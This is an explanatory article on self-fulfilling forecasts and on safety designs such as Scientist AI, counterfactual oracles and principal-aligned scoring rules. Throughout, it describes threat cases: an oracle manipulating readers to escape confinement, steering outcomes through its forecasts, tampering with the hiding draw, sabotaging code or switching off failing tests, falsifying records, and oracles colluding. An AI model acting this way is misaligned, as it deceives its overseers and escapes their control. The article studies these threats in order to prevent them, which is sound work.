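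The Predictor receives a statement *y* and some context *x*, and returns the probability that *y* is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior *P*(*y* | *x*, *D*), where *D* is a fixed dataset. This is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a prior and updating only on that dataset. The prior gives some weight to every causal theory of the world, and more to simpler ones. The data then shift weight towards the theories that explain them best.

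Suppose that under one theory depositors react to published forecasts, and under another they react only to a bank's losses. Both theories start with equal weight. In one episode in the dataset, a newspaper printed an alarming forecast about a healthy bank and depositors withdrew their money. If this was 80% likely under the first theory and 20% likely under the second, the weights become 80% and 20%.

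Training minimises an objective *J*, which is zero only when every answer matches the posterior. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for so many statements, so the trained network only approximates it. Bengio and colleagues list the properties *J* must have but do not give a finished formula.

They also require that the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing among its saved versions not depend on the effects of releasing an answer. This rules out the method of the company that published forecasts from ten versions and kept the most accurate one. The company could still compare the versions on the fixed dataset, as developers who train on settled questions can.

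The ban on using forecasts' consequences in training covers predicted and desired consequences as well as actual ones. A developer may not even penalise versions of the model whose forecasts would cause bank runs, because that would train the model to choose its forecasts for their effects. Separate software is meant to prevent harm by deciding which answers to release.

Human writing could also introduce goals, since people write to persuade, sell and reassure. The developers therefore rewrite most text as a record of who said what. "The bank is sound" becomes "the bank's chairman said on 3 May that the bank was sound", and the Predictor has to infer whether the chairman was right. This is meant to make the Predictor explain people's goals instead of imitating them. Its training also starts from random weights rather than an existing language model, so it would not inherit the kind of reward-seeking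 found late in o3's training.

### Forecasting the effects of a forecast

A Predictor that didn't model readers' reactions would forecast bank runs poorly. Bengio and colleagues want it to forecast the effects of its own forecasts, so they treat each released forecast as an intervention, meaning something set from outside.

Someone who makes a newspaper print a 90% chance of a run on a bank learns nothing about the bank's accounts by doing so, but depositors will still react to the number. So when the Predictor considers an intervention, it may change its beliefs about the future but not about the past.

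In *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), each training question asks how likely an event would be if the model gave the answer *q*, even though the model may in fact give a different answer. In the earlier bank-run example, the correct reply is 24.6% if the newspaper prints 30%. This reply describes how depositors behave. The Predictor can't improve its training score by making that reply come true, because training never scores it on what happens after a release.

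If the Predictor is unsure how depositors react, it averages over its theories. Suppose that printing 90% would make the chance of a run 90% under the first theory above and 10% under its rival. If the Predictor gives these theories weights of 80% and 20%, it should answer 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

The AI still needs data to learn how forecasts change outcomes. Ordinary records are a poor guide because a public forecast usually changes at the same time as the news that prompted it, so their effects are hard to separate. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial opportunities for forecasts to change outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating hypothetical questions about such effects is an open problem.

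One possible objective has two parts. The first fits the Predictor's theories to the dataset, and the second extends those theories to questions about the future. A stop-gradient between them prevents the second part from revising the theories. Without it, training on questions about consequences could change the Predictor's theories about why banks fail. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this construction satisfies their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

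### Swapping equally likely futures

That definition uses a symmetry. Suppose a fair coin will decide tomorrow which of two otherwise identical towns gets a new hospital. If we swap the towns in every possible future, all the probabilities stay the same. Suppose also that training favours Predictors whose forecasts help the northern town. After the swap, the same training would favour Predictors whose forecasts help the southern town, so it does not treat the two futures alike. Training that ignores consequences would behave the same way before and after the swap.

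Formally, let σ be a reversible rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and doesn't change the prior probability of any event. Let σ*Q* be the Predictor *Q* after the same relabelling. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

*J*(σ*Q*) = *J*(*Q*) and ν(σ*Q*′ | σ*Q*) = ν(*Q*′ | *Q*),

where ν(*Q*′ | *Q*) is the probability that one training step turns *Q* into *Q*′. In other words, relabelling equally likely futures doesn't change the loss, and training takes the relabelled steps with the same probabilities as the original ones.

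The Bayesian posterior has this symmetry because the swap changes neither the data nor the prior. A Predictor that answers 50% to everything also has it, so invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy. A half-trained network will usually lack the symmetry because its errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose the requirement on the training process rather than on each intermediate network.

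### A random walk that follows its forecasts

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, which is kept between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore a fixed point, so a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated while steering the marker left or right.

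To steer the marker to +10, the forecaster announces 75% whenever the marker is left of +10 and 25% whenever it is right of +10. Starting from 0, the marker then takes 20 steps on average to reach +10. If the forecaster always said 50%, the marker would have less than a 3% chance of reaching it within 20 steps.

The relevant swap is a mirror. It exchanges left and right in every future by reversing each random draw and replacing each forecast *q* with 1 − *q*. This leaves the prior unchanged if all forecasts were equally likely beforehand, which Bengio and colleagues assume. A consequence-invariant Predictor must then satisfy

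*Q*(right at position *z*) = 1 − *Q*(right at position −*z*).

If it says 75% at +3, it must say 25% at −3. The table applies this test to four strategies.

| Strategy | Forecast of a right step at −3 | At 0 | At +3 | Passes the mirror test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Steer towards +10 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Hold the marker near 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
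| Push the marker away from 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | Yes |

A consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer the marker towards +10 from both sides, because any pull towards +10 comes with an equal pull towards −10 at the mirrored position. But a Predictor that holds the marker at zero still passes the test, because zero is its own mirror image.

Pushing the marker away from 0 also passes. Both of these strategies have an expected quadratic score of 0.625 at every position except 0, compared with 0.5 for always saying 50%. The symmetry therefore prevents a Predictor from favouring one of two mirror-image outcomes, but only the ban on consequence signals removes the reward for favouring a more predictable world.

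The other limit concerns how many swaps exist. In a second example, the marker moves around a ring, and a random shift after the forecasts are released makes every starting position equally likely. All positions are then interchangeable, so an invariant Predictor can't steer towards any of them.

Few real events are this symmetrical. A bank's failure and its survival, for example, have different probabilities and different aftermaths. One could still swap equally likely futures at the level of individual random events, but describing the swapped event might take a sentence too long for the Predictor, which only answers queries of limited length. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

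### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Training only approaches the posterior, so it could produce an imperfect Predictor that causes harm. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this for a harmful event *H* that the designers choose, such as the system escaping human oversight.

They assume that a guardrail checks each answer. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software, which they call the scaffold, asks the Predictor how likely *H* is with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H* (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)) by a set amount or more. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail still raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a second limit, compared with never answering. This comparison uses probabilities from the Bayesian posterior.

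The theorem is that, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by grouping Predictors into bands with similar values of *J*. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialised. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

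The proof is short because an average over bands can't exceed the worst band. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that both factors are small, and nobody can compute either of them directly.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that has to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. Independence is doubtful, though, because one mistaken belief, such as thinking flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors.

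An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one, treating a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per query. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, the harmful dimensions contain 1% of the squared error on average, and the chance that they contain at least 10% is below 10^−313 by the appendix's formula. But errors can collect in the harmful dimensions if *J* hardly changes along them, and dangerous Predictors may then be far more common.

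The argument for a small C_bad is that training without consequence signals could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. The earlier research on trait hitchhiking suggests such accidents can happen. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether the dangerous Predictors in a band differ from the others in anything the optimiser responds to, such as the size of the gradients.

The paper also gives a simpler result that doesn't need C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. The posterior's safety is another assumption, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add too much.

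The theorem is of limited help with bank runs because it concerns harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, whereas a single accurate forecast could start a run. The scaffold has to protect against that.

### Who chooses among several accurate forecasts?

The Predictor can estimate how likely an event would be after each possible forecast, but the scaffold has to choose which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for a fixed point, which is a forecast that matches the event's probability once it is published. The bank run example has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%.

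They require an explicit, audited rule for choosing among these, and they allow it to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. Under that rule, the newspaper would print 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues mention an alternative rule that ignores consequences and picks the forecast that commits least about the future. If this means the most uncertain forecast, the newspaper would print 60%, and ignoring the consequences would have made a run more likely than not.

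The guardrail could prevent this. Suppose a run has a 12% chance if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing a forecast of 60% would raise the log-odds of a run by about 2.4, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold it. The guardrail would release a forecast of 10%, which slightly lowers the risk.

If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can publish the forecast with the smallest error. In the earlier Covid example, that forecast is exactly 50%. It doesn't trigger distancing, so the outbreak is certain and the forecast is 50 points too low. The scaffold could instead decline to answer.

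Moving the choice of forecast into software lets people read and dispute the rule, which they can't do with a preference inside a neural network. But if either of two election forecasts would come true once published, and they favour different candidates, there may be no agreed harm to minimise, and whoever wrote the rule would have some power over the result.

### Can an outsider check the training?

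Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariance is difficult to test by observing answers. To show a violation, a tester must find a swap that preserves the prior and moves the event in question, then show that the Predictor treats the two versions differently. Even then, the difference might only be an innocent error, since an imperfect network need not be symmetrical.

Reading the training code is more promising. An auditor could check what enters the objective and how the developer chose among saved versions of the model. But this would test compliance with the plain-language ban, and the ban's exact relation to the symmetry is unsettled. Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective that rewards preferred outcomes must break the symmetry, but they leave the general relationship to future work.

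The safety bound is easier to refute than to confirm. Testers could search a narrow band of *J* for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would show that R_shell is large, but finding none would prove little. The most important bands would be especially hard to sample, because a randomly initialised network will almost never be as accurate as a trained one.

### When forecasts enter the next dataset

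The dataset stays fixed during a training run while the world changes, so a developer will eventually want a newer one. The newer dataset may record events that the previous Predictor's forecasts influenced.

Bengio and colleagues allow this provided those events enter only as ordinary observations for a later run. They argue that the current Predictor gains nothing by manipulating future data because it is trained only on the fixed dataset. This addresses the worry about a motive within one run, but not what happens over a series of runs, because the symmetry applies only to swaps that leave the past unchanged. Once the effects of a forecast are in the dataset, they are part of the past, and invariance doesn't constrain them.

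A new Predictor can get a distorted picture of the world if its training data omits earlier forecasts and how people responded to them. Suppose a Predictor forecasts many burglaries in one district, the police send more patrols there, and the patrols record more burglaries. A new Predictor trained only on the burglary counts could match its target perfectly and still overestimate how dangerous the district is. If the dataset also included the forecast and the patrols, the new Predictor could work out why the counts rose.

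Even a complete log may not show how forecasts affect events. In the earlier example with a fixed point of 80% and a slope of 0.2, publishing 50% makes the event happen 74% of the time. If the first Predictor published 50% on every such question, its successor could learn the 74% frequency from the log, but not how that frequency would change with a different forecast. To find out, the developer would have to publish a range of forecasts, including some it knew were inaccurate, or run separate experiments. Hiding some forecasts until their events are over would at least show how often such events happen when no forecast is published.

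Influence could also return through selection. A laboratory might train a new Predictor every year and keep the designs whose live forecasts had been most accurate, which would repeat population-based training on a timescale of years. This would break Bengio and colleagues' rule that outcomes after deployment must not shape the selection of future Predictors. The rule is hard to keep because few organisations would continue with a design whose forecasts had failed in use.

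### Objections and progress

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay written before the 2026 paper, argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as AI agents, and that the method would fall short in theory and practice. It also questions how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. Using interventions partly addresses this question, since the Predictor now models the effects of its own released forecasts.

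The objection about agents is harder to dismiss, because a program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as other software plays the highest-rated move. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around the Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor is not. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that use the Predictor.

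The network could also still have a hidden goal. One component of the design puts the Predictor's reasoning into sentences, which the Predictor then checks for consistency. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might still hold beliefs it can't express this way, and could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that making an AI honest requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. Those changes are large, because developers would have to rewrite an enormous body of text as attributed claims and train a new model from scratch. The 2026 paper specifies what the rewriting must achieve but doesn't give an algorithm for it. The paper also suggests a cheaper experiment, fine-tuning an existing language model with the new objective and data to see whether it becomes safer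 or reasons more accurately.

LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained Predictor by early December 2026. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and they would evaluate each component in turn. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the core components at scale. In September, Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, still described Scientist AI in terms of "design requirements". According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

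The first of these will be a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. It will estimate how likely an action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high, so its forecasts will change the events they describe. Its developers will be able to check only its forecasts about actions it allows, because a conditional forecast can be checked only if its condition comes true.

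## Can an AI be scored only on forecasts that nobody reads?

Unlike the Scientist AI Predictor, the counterfactual oracle learns from live questions, but only when nobody has read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed it in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for a deliberately pessimistic case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle would earn the maximum reward by escaping its confinement and knows at least one answer that would lead people to release it.

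### How hiding changes the best answer

As in the earlier stock-price example, a random draw made after the oracle submits its forecast decides whether people read it. If the forecast stays hidden, a machine later looks up the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the principal gives the oracle a reward of zero, shuts it down and only then reads the forecast.

In symbols, the reward is

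*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *F* is the outcome, *o* is the oracle's answer, *S* is the scoring rule, and *I* is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

The expected reward is the chance that the answer is hidden multiplied by the expected score when it is hidden. The oracle can't change that chance, so it can gain only by raising the expected score. A hidden answer can't have changed the outcome, so the usual proof that honesty earns the best score applies. The best answer is therefore the true forecast for a world in which nobody reads it. The oracle answers before the draw, so it has to give this same answer even when people do read it.

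Suppose the bank in the earlier example has a 12% chance of a run if the newspaper prints no forecast. If the principal scored published forecasts, the oracle would do best by forecasting a certain run, with an expected quadratic score of 0.89. When the forecast is hidden, forecasting a certain run has an expected score of −0.76, while forecasting 12% has an expected score of 0.79. The counterfactual oracle therefore forecasts 12%, and printing this changes the chance of a run to about 11%. A message that persuaded people to free the oracle would earn it no reward, because the reward is fixed at zero before anyone reads the message.

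### What it costs to hide one forecast in a hundred

If the draw hides one forecast in a hundred, the oracle learns slowly, because only hidden forecasts are scored. Turtel and colleagues trained their 2026 system on 5,120 settled questions. A counterfactual oracle would have to answer about 512,000 live questions to collect as many scores.

The principal also can't use the hidden forecasts. In the earlier hospital example, extra care cuts certain patients' chance of dying from 90% to 20%, but they get it only if the hospital sees a high forecast. With 1,000 such patients, the draw would hide about ten forecasts. About nine of those ten patients would die instead of two, so collecting ten training scores would lead to about seven more deaths.

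The hospital loses the use of one forecast for every score, however few it hides. Hiding fewer only makes the scores arrive more slowly. The hospital also can't hide only the forecasts for healthy patients, because the oracle could then tell which forecasts might be scored and would have no incentive to be accurate about the others.

A hidden answer also needs an outcome to be scored against. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. *Contest*, a post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, applies this to research funding. The principal asks which team would most consistently outperform a random rival, and commits to funding two randomly chosen teams for a year if the draw hides the answer.

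According to *results of usd1 000 oracle contest*, the best suggestions for a counterfactual oracle were to ask it what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult piece of work themselves. When the draw hides the oracle's answer, people have to do the work so that the answer can be scored against their result. The other 99 times in 100, they can read the oracle's answer instead.

### Limiting what the oracle can say

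Armstrong and O'Rorke's alternative is the low-bandwidth oracle. People read all its answers and the principal scores them all, but it can choose only from a short list of answers that seem safe, which in the extreme case are just yes and no. In another version, it names the company whose shares it expects to do best over the next week. If there are ten companies, it earns 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst and something in between for the rest.

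This design wastes no forecasts, and its short list of answers prevents elaborate manipulation, but even a one-word answer can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. The bank run question fails this test. If the newspaper prints nothing, a run is unlikely, so the best answer is "no". But if readers treat "yes" as a forecast of 100% and "no" as a forecast of 0%, then by the earlier formula "yes" comes true 94.6% of the time and "no" 91.9% of the time, so the oracle does best by answering "yes" and causing a run.

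Combining short answers can also be unsafe. Suppose the principal trusts any five-bit message, which allows 32 answers, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could supply five bits each, but the combined ten bits could also form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if the principal can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

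### Four oracles and one quantity

In 2019, Armstrong compared these designs on a simple numerical problem. An oracle forecasts a number between −5 and 5, and the forecast affects the number that then occurs. The oracle's loss is the squared difference between the two. The problem has two fixed points, −2 and 4, but outcomes vary much more around 4. Forecasts in a tiny region around 2.5 represent cheating, such as hacking the set-up or tricking a human, and incur no loss.

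| Oracle | How it chooses | Where it settles | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | Averages all past outcomes, ignoring its own effect on them | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
| Low-bandwidth | Tries the 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in the rest | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Tries 101 numbers, 0.1 apart, and keeps the best | 2.5, by cheating | 0 |
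| Counterfactual | Averages outcomes from the 10% of turns when its forecast was hidden | 1 | 0 on hidden turns, not counting random variation |

The deluded oracle behaves like the repeatedly retrained model described earlier, which settles on a fixed point regardless of its score. When the oracle reaches −5 instead of 4, it stops there only because −5 is the limit of the scale. Without that limit, its forecasts would keep falling.

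The low-bandwidth oracle avoids cheating only because 2.5 isn't a whole number. It also settles on an inaccurate forecast in about half the runs. When it forecasts −3, the outcome is always −4, but the penalty for this predictable error is no larger than the penalty for the random variation around −2.

The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from finding the cheat, because cheating doesn't work on hidden turns. Its forecast of 1 is correct for those turns, where the only remaining loss is 1, from random variation. When people read the forecast, the average outcome and the loss both rise to 2, so its published forecasts are less accurate than the low-bandwidth oracle's.

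### The same idea in ordinary training

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) shows that the counterfactual oracle is close to standard practice. A developer trains a model on labelled examples, then keeps training it after deployment on randomly selected live questions. The only unusual requirement is that the model's answer must not affect the label, so a person working out the label can see the question but not the model's answer.

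Paul Christiano's essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why the random choice matters. Ordinary training data goes out of date and can contain patterns that don't hold once the model is in use. If the developer chooses the training examples unpredictably, after the model has answered, they can't differ noticeably from the other live questions. So a model that behaves well on the training examples must behave well on the rest. Christiano expects less demanding methods to be good enough in most cases, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator for this.

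The design doesn't need a reward function either. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) describes a version that just predicts the next observation in a sequence. The set-up adds a special marker to the sequence whenever it hides a forecast, and the model always predicts as if the marker were about to appear. Comparing this prediction with one made without assuming the marker gives an estimate of how much the forecast could influence the event.

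Comparing outcomes gives a more direct estimate of publication's effect, because hiding forecasts at random amounts to a randomised trial of publishing them. If an event happens 40% of the time after hidden forecasts and 50% of the time after published ones, publication probably added ten percentage points. With 100 hidden forecasts, the margin of error would also be about ten points. If one forecast in a hundred is hidden, the principal would therefore need well over 10,000 questions to measure an effect of that size.

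In practice, a developer can follow a simpler rule: if a forecast will be used for training, nobody reads it before the event resolves. The developer seals the forecast, records the outcome, updates the model, and can then open the forecast. The rule has to cover trading programs and other AI systems too, because a trade based on a sealed forecast can move a price just as publishing the forecast can. The developer also has to use only sealed forecasts when choosing between versions of the model.

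This rule has little downside if the developer seals extra forecasts that nobody was waiting for. It also prevents the leakage that can occur when training on settled events, since no web page can reveal an outcome that hasn't happened yet. But if the extra questions differ noticeably from the ones people care about, Christiano's guarantee no longer holds. The rule also doesn't protect against a model that optimizes its score on later questions, because a published forecast could make those questions easier.

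### Is the unread world the one that matters?

An AI scored only on forecasts that nobody reads can still be wrong when people read its forecasts, as an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors read it, each profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero. But when investors read its forecast of 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company made 7.8. The only accurate public forecast would have been 10.5.

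Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that a forecast that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong situation, because anyone reading it knows that it has been read. Whether this matters depends on what the principal wants to know. A hospital deciding who needs extra care wants the chance of death if nobody acts on the forecast, which is 90%. An investor wants to know what the company will actually earn. The objection therefore limits the design to questions like the hospital's and to events that forecasts barely affect.

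Even when nobody reads the hospital's forecast, doctors might give a patient extra care for other reasons, and the oracle would take this into account. What happens when a forecast goes unread could also become stranger as people come to depend on forecasts. If traders expect a forecast every morning and panic when none appears, the oracle will learn to predict the panic.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule, so that it has no choice about what to report. For simple questions, under a mild assumption about people's reactions, the set is a range from the event's probability with no forecast to the fixed point reached by repeatedly publishing a forecast and asking again. For the bank, the range would be 10% to 12%, or 65% to 90% if a run were 65% likely without a forecast. Proper scoring rules don't work well for sets, so a developer would probably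 have to calculate the range from a trained forecaster's predictions instead of rewarding a model for reporting it.

One could also ask a model to assume that nobody will read its answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests telling it to suppose that its output is deleted immediately. But if this assumption contradicts the model's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could count as correct. Random hiding avoids this problem because one answer in a hundred really does go unread.

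### Tampering with the draw

The proof that honesty scores best requires that the oracle can neither predict nor influence the draw that decides which forecasts are hidden. If the oracle could recognise the hidden forecasts in advance, it could be accurate on those alone and give its readers false forecasts without lowering its score.

If the oracle could influence the draw that decides whether a forecast is hidden, it might try to be scored more or less often. In the bank example, an honest forecast has an expected quadratic score of 0.79 when hidden and a reward of zero when read, so the oracle would gain by having all its forecasts hidden. Under the logarithmic rule, scores are never above zero, so it would gain by having none of them hidden. The principal could remove both incentives by setting the constant reward for read forecasts equal to the expected score, but would have to know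 that score for each question.

The proof is a special case of indifference methods, which adjust an agent's reward to make it indifferent to a particular event. In a companion paper, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if nothing the agent does can change its probability. They prove that an agent that gets a constant reward whenever an unriggable event happens will act as if that event were impossible. For example, someone who gets the same payment whenever a coin lands heads, however they bet, will bet on tails at any odds. In the same way, the counterfactual oracle acts as if nobody could ever read its answer.

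The main example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to adults and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Humans check the ID of 1% of guests, and if they find a teenager wearing a wristband, they remove it and penalise the robot. Judging age by appearance is right two-thirds of the time and earns the robot about 0.50 per guest, but giving everyone a wristband earns it 0.99. If the robot is rewarded only for guests whose ID a human checks, the extra wristbands don't increase its reward, and it serves only those it judges to be adults.

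An oracle that controlled the draw would defeat the design. This is one of the easier dangers to prevent, though, because the principal can make the draw on a separate machine after the oracle has submitted its answer and shut down.

### Acting outside the answer

Even when nobody reads a forecast, the forecaster can still change the outcome through its other actions. The agent that predicts whether a software project will miss its deadline can also edit the project's code. In an earlier example, forcing a 60% event to near certainty was worth about £460 to the forecaster. If the principal hides and scores only one forecast in a hundred, and the agent doesn't know which, the same sabotage is worth about £4.60 per project on average. The agent would have to sabotage about a hundred projects to collect the £460 once. If the principal multiplies the stakes by 100 to make up for the rare scores,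 sabotaging each project is worth about £460 on average again.

The counterfactual oracle is safe only if its answer is its sole influence on the world, so the design fails for any agent that can directly affect the event or its record. To make it safe, the principal would have to take away the agent's access to the code.

Even an oracle without tools runs on a computer that might have flaws. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that even if the scoring system is hard to hack, the principal is still running a system that is looking for ways to do harm. Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't reward hacking the scoring system, so the question is what goals the model forms during training. Dai first thought it would be enough if the model tried to minimize its real error instead of the recorded one, but then noticed that such a model could still reduce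 its real error by changing the outcome. A safe model would have to ignore any influence it had on the outcome, and Dai doubted that training would naturally produce such a model.

### Several oracles at once

Suppose two newspapers each use a counterfactual oracle to forecast the same bank run, and each forecast is hidden at random, independently of the other. When one newspaper's forecast is hidden, readers still see the other's 99 times in 100. Each oracle therefore learns to predict how depositors react to the other oracle's forecast. If both start at 65%, both will drift up to about 88%, even though the chance of a run would be only 12% if neither forecast were published. The forecasts become self-fulfilling, which hiding them was meant to prevent, even though neither oracle has any incentive to cause a run.

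The newspapers can solve this by sharing one draw, so that either both forecasts appear or neither does. Both oracles then go back to forecasting 12%. For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question after the draw has hidden the first one's answer. A company can easily follow these rules for its own oracles, but competitors would have to agree on a common draw.

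Very capable oracles might also cooperate deliberately. With separate draws, people sometimes read one oracle's answer while the other's is hidden and has yet to be scored. Each oracle could therefore include a message that leads its readers to build an AI that makes the other's forecast come true, expecting the other to do the same. Rubi and Johannes distinguish oracles that reason this way from causal oracles, which consider only the effects of their own predictions. A causal oracle would not start such an exchange, since its message would not raise its own score. But it could still be drawn in if the other oracle first committed itself in a way that made a harmful answer the best reply.

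### Messages from a future AI

An oracle could also pass on a message from an AI that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the principal asks for the text of a research paper that people would write next year, but in the world where nobody reads the answer, a hostile AI takes control before then. The most accurate answer is whatever that AI would write. In a related problem on Wei Dai's list, the oracle expects a hostile agent to take over its reward, so it chooses its answer to benefit that agent, which might, for example, reward answers that lead people to build it sooner.

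If several forecasts cover overlapping periods, the message could travel back further than the period any one of them covers. An oracle running in June might copy it from July, and an oracle running in May might copy it from June. The principal can prevent this by keeping the periods short, by setting a date that no forecast may extend past, or, whenever the draw hides the answer to a question, by also hiding every forecast made during that question's period.

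Both this problem and deliberate cooperation between oracles require an answer with room for a message. A probability rounded to a whole percentage point has only 101 possible values, which is less than seven bits, so rounding makes both very difficult, whereas a research paper has plenty of room. The danger is therefore a strong reason not to use a very capable counterfactual oracle for the kind of work that won the contest, but only a weak reason not to ask it for the chance of a bank run.

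## Can a payment rule make interference unprofitable?

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, but the principal can't use the forecasts that train it. A principal who wants to read and score every forecast needs a payment rule under which the forecaster loses more by causing a bad event than it gains from the extra accuracy.

### A bonus when the bad event doesn't happen

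A public prediction market on terrorist attacks could reward terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether a product will ship could reward an employee for sabotaging the product. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) uses these examples to introduce principal-aligned mechanisms, which never give a forecaster an incentive to act against the principal's interests. The paper identifies all the proper scoring rules that have this property.

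One such rule combines the Brier penalty with a bonus of 1 if the bad event doesn't happen. If *p* is the stated chance of an attack, and *x* is 1 if an attack happens and 0 if it doesn't, the forecaster earns

−(*p* − *x*)² + (1 − *x*).

The formula for the bonus doesn't include the forecast, so the rule is still proper. An honest forecaster who thinks an attack has probability *q* expects −*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*), which simplifies to (1 − *q*)².

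| True chance of an attack | Expected reward without the bonus | Expected reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster who turns a 10% chance of an attack into a certainty gains 0.09 without the bonus but loses 0.81 with it. A smaller bonus would not always be enough. With a bonus of 0.5, an honest forecaster would expect −0.04 when an attack was 90% likely and 0 when it was certain, so they would still gain by making a likely attack certain. The bonus doesn't weaken the incentive to do research, because it changes the slope of the reward curve but not its curvature.

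The bonus gets expensive when there are many forecasters. In the usual design for an automated prediction market, each forecaster is paid only for improving on the previous forecast, so the total payout depends on the first and last forecasts, not on the number of forecasters. If the market opens at 50% and the principal pays £1,000 per unit of Brier score, the total is at most £250. But if any of 100 employees could sabotage the product, each of them needs a bonus, and the principal owes £100,000 when the product ships. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any principal-aligned mechanism costs more than an ordinary one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. This matters less for AIs in training, whose reward is a number rather than money.

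### What the bonus pays for

The bonus also rewards the forecaster for preventing the event by any means. Preventing an attack that had a 10% chance of happening gains the forecaster 0.19 with the bonus, compared with 0.09 without it. That is welcome if the forecaster tips off the police, but an AI agent that earns a bonus when a product ships on time could switch off the tests that the product is failing. The principal pays according to the record of what happened, so falsifying the record also earns the bonus.

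The rule doesn't guarantee honesty when the forecast changes the event. In the earlier bank-run example, the plain quadratic score is highest for a forecast of 100%, which makes a run very likely. With the bonus, the highest-scoring forecast is about 2%, and the chance of a run is about 8%. The forecaster no longer gains by causing a run, but it understates the risk by about six percentage points.

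The principal also has to specify which outcomes are bad. That is easy for a terrorist attack and much harder for an election or a change in interest rates. Even for a bank run, the bonus ignores side effects. A forecaster that persuaded the government to guarantee every deposit would collect the bonus, however much the guarantee cost taxpayers. To prevent this, the principal would have to list such costs and put a price on each. Shi and colleagues extend their analysis to cases where the principal's preferences are uncertain, and find a similar overpayment.

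### Audits and fixed pay

A principal can punish misreporting instead of paying for good outcomes. Chan gives the example of a financial institution that misreports an economic figure and has to hand over its documents. In Chan's model of a yes-or-no event, an audit is more likely to catch a forecaster the further its report is from the event's probability before anyone published a forecast.

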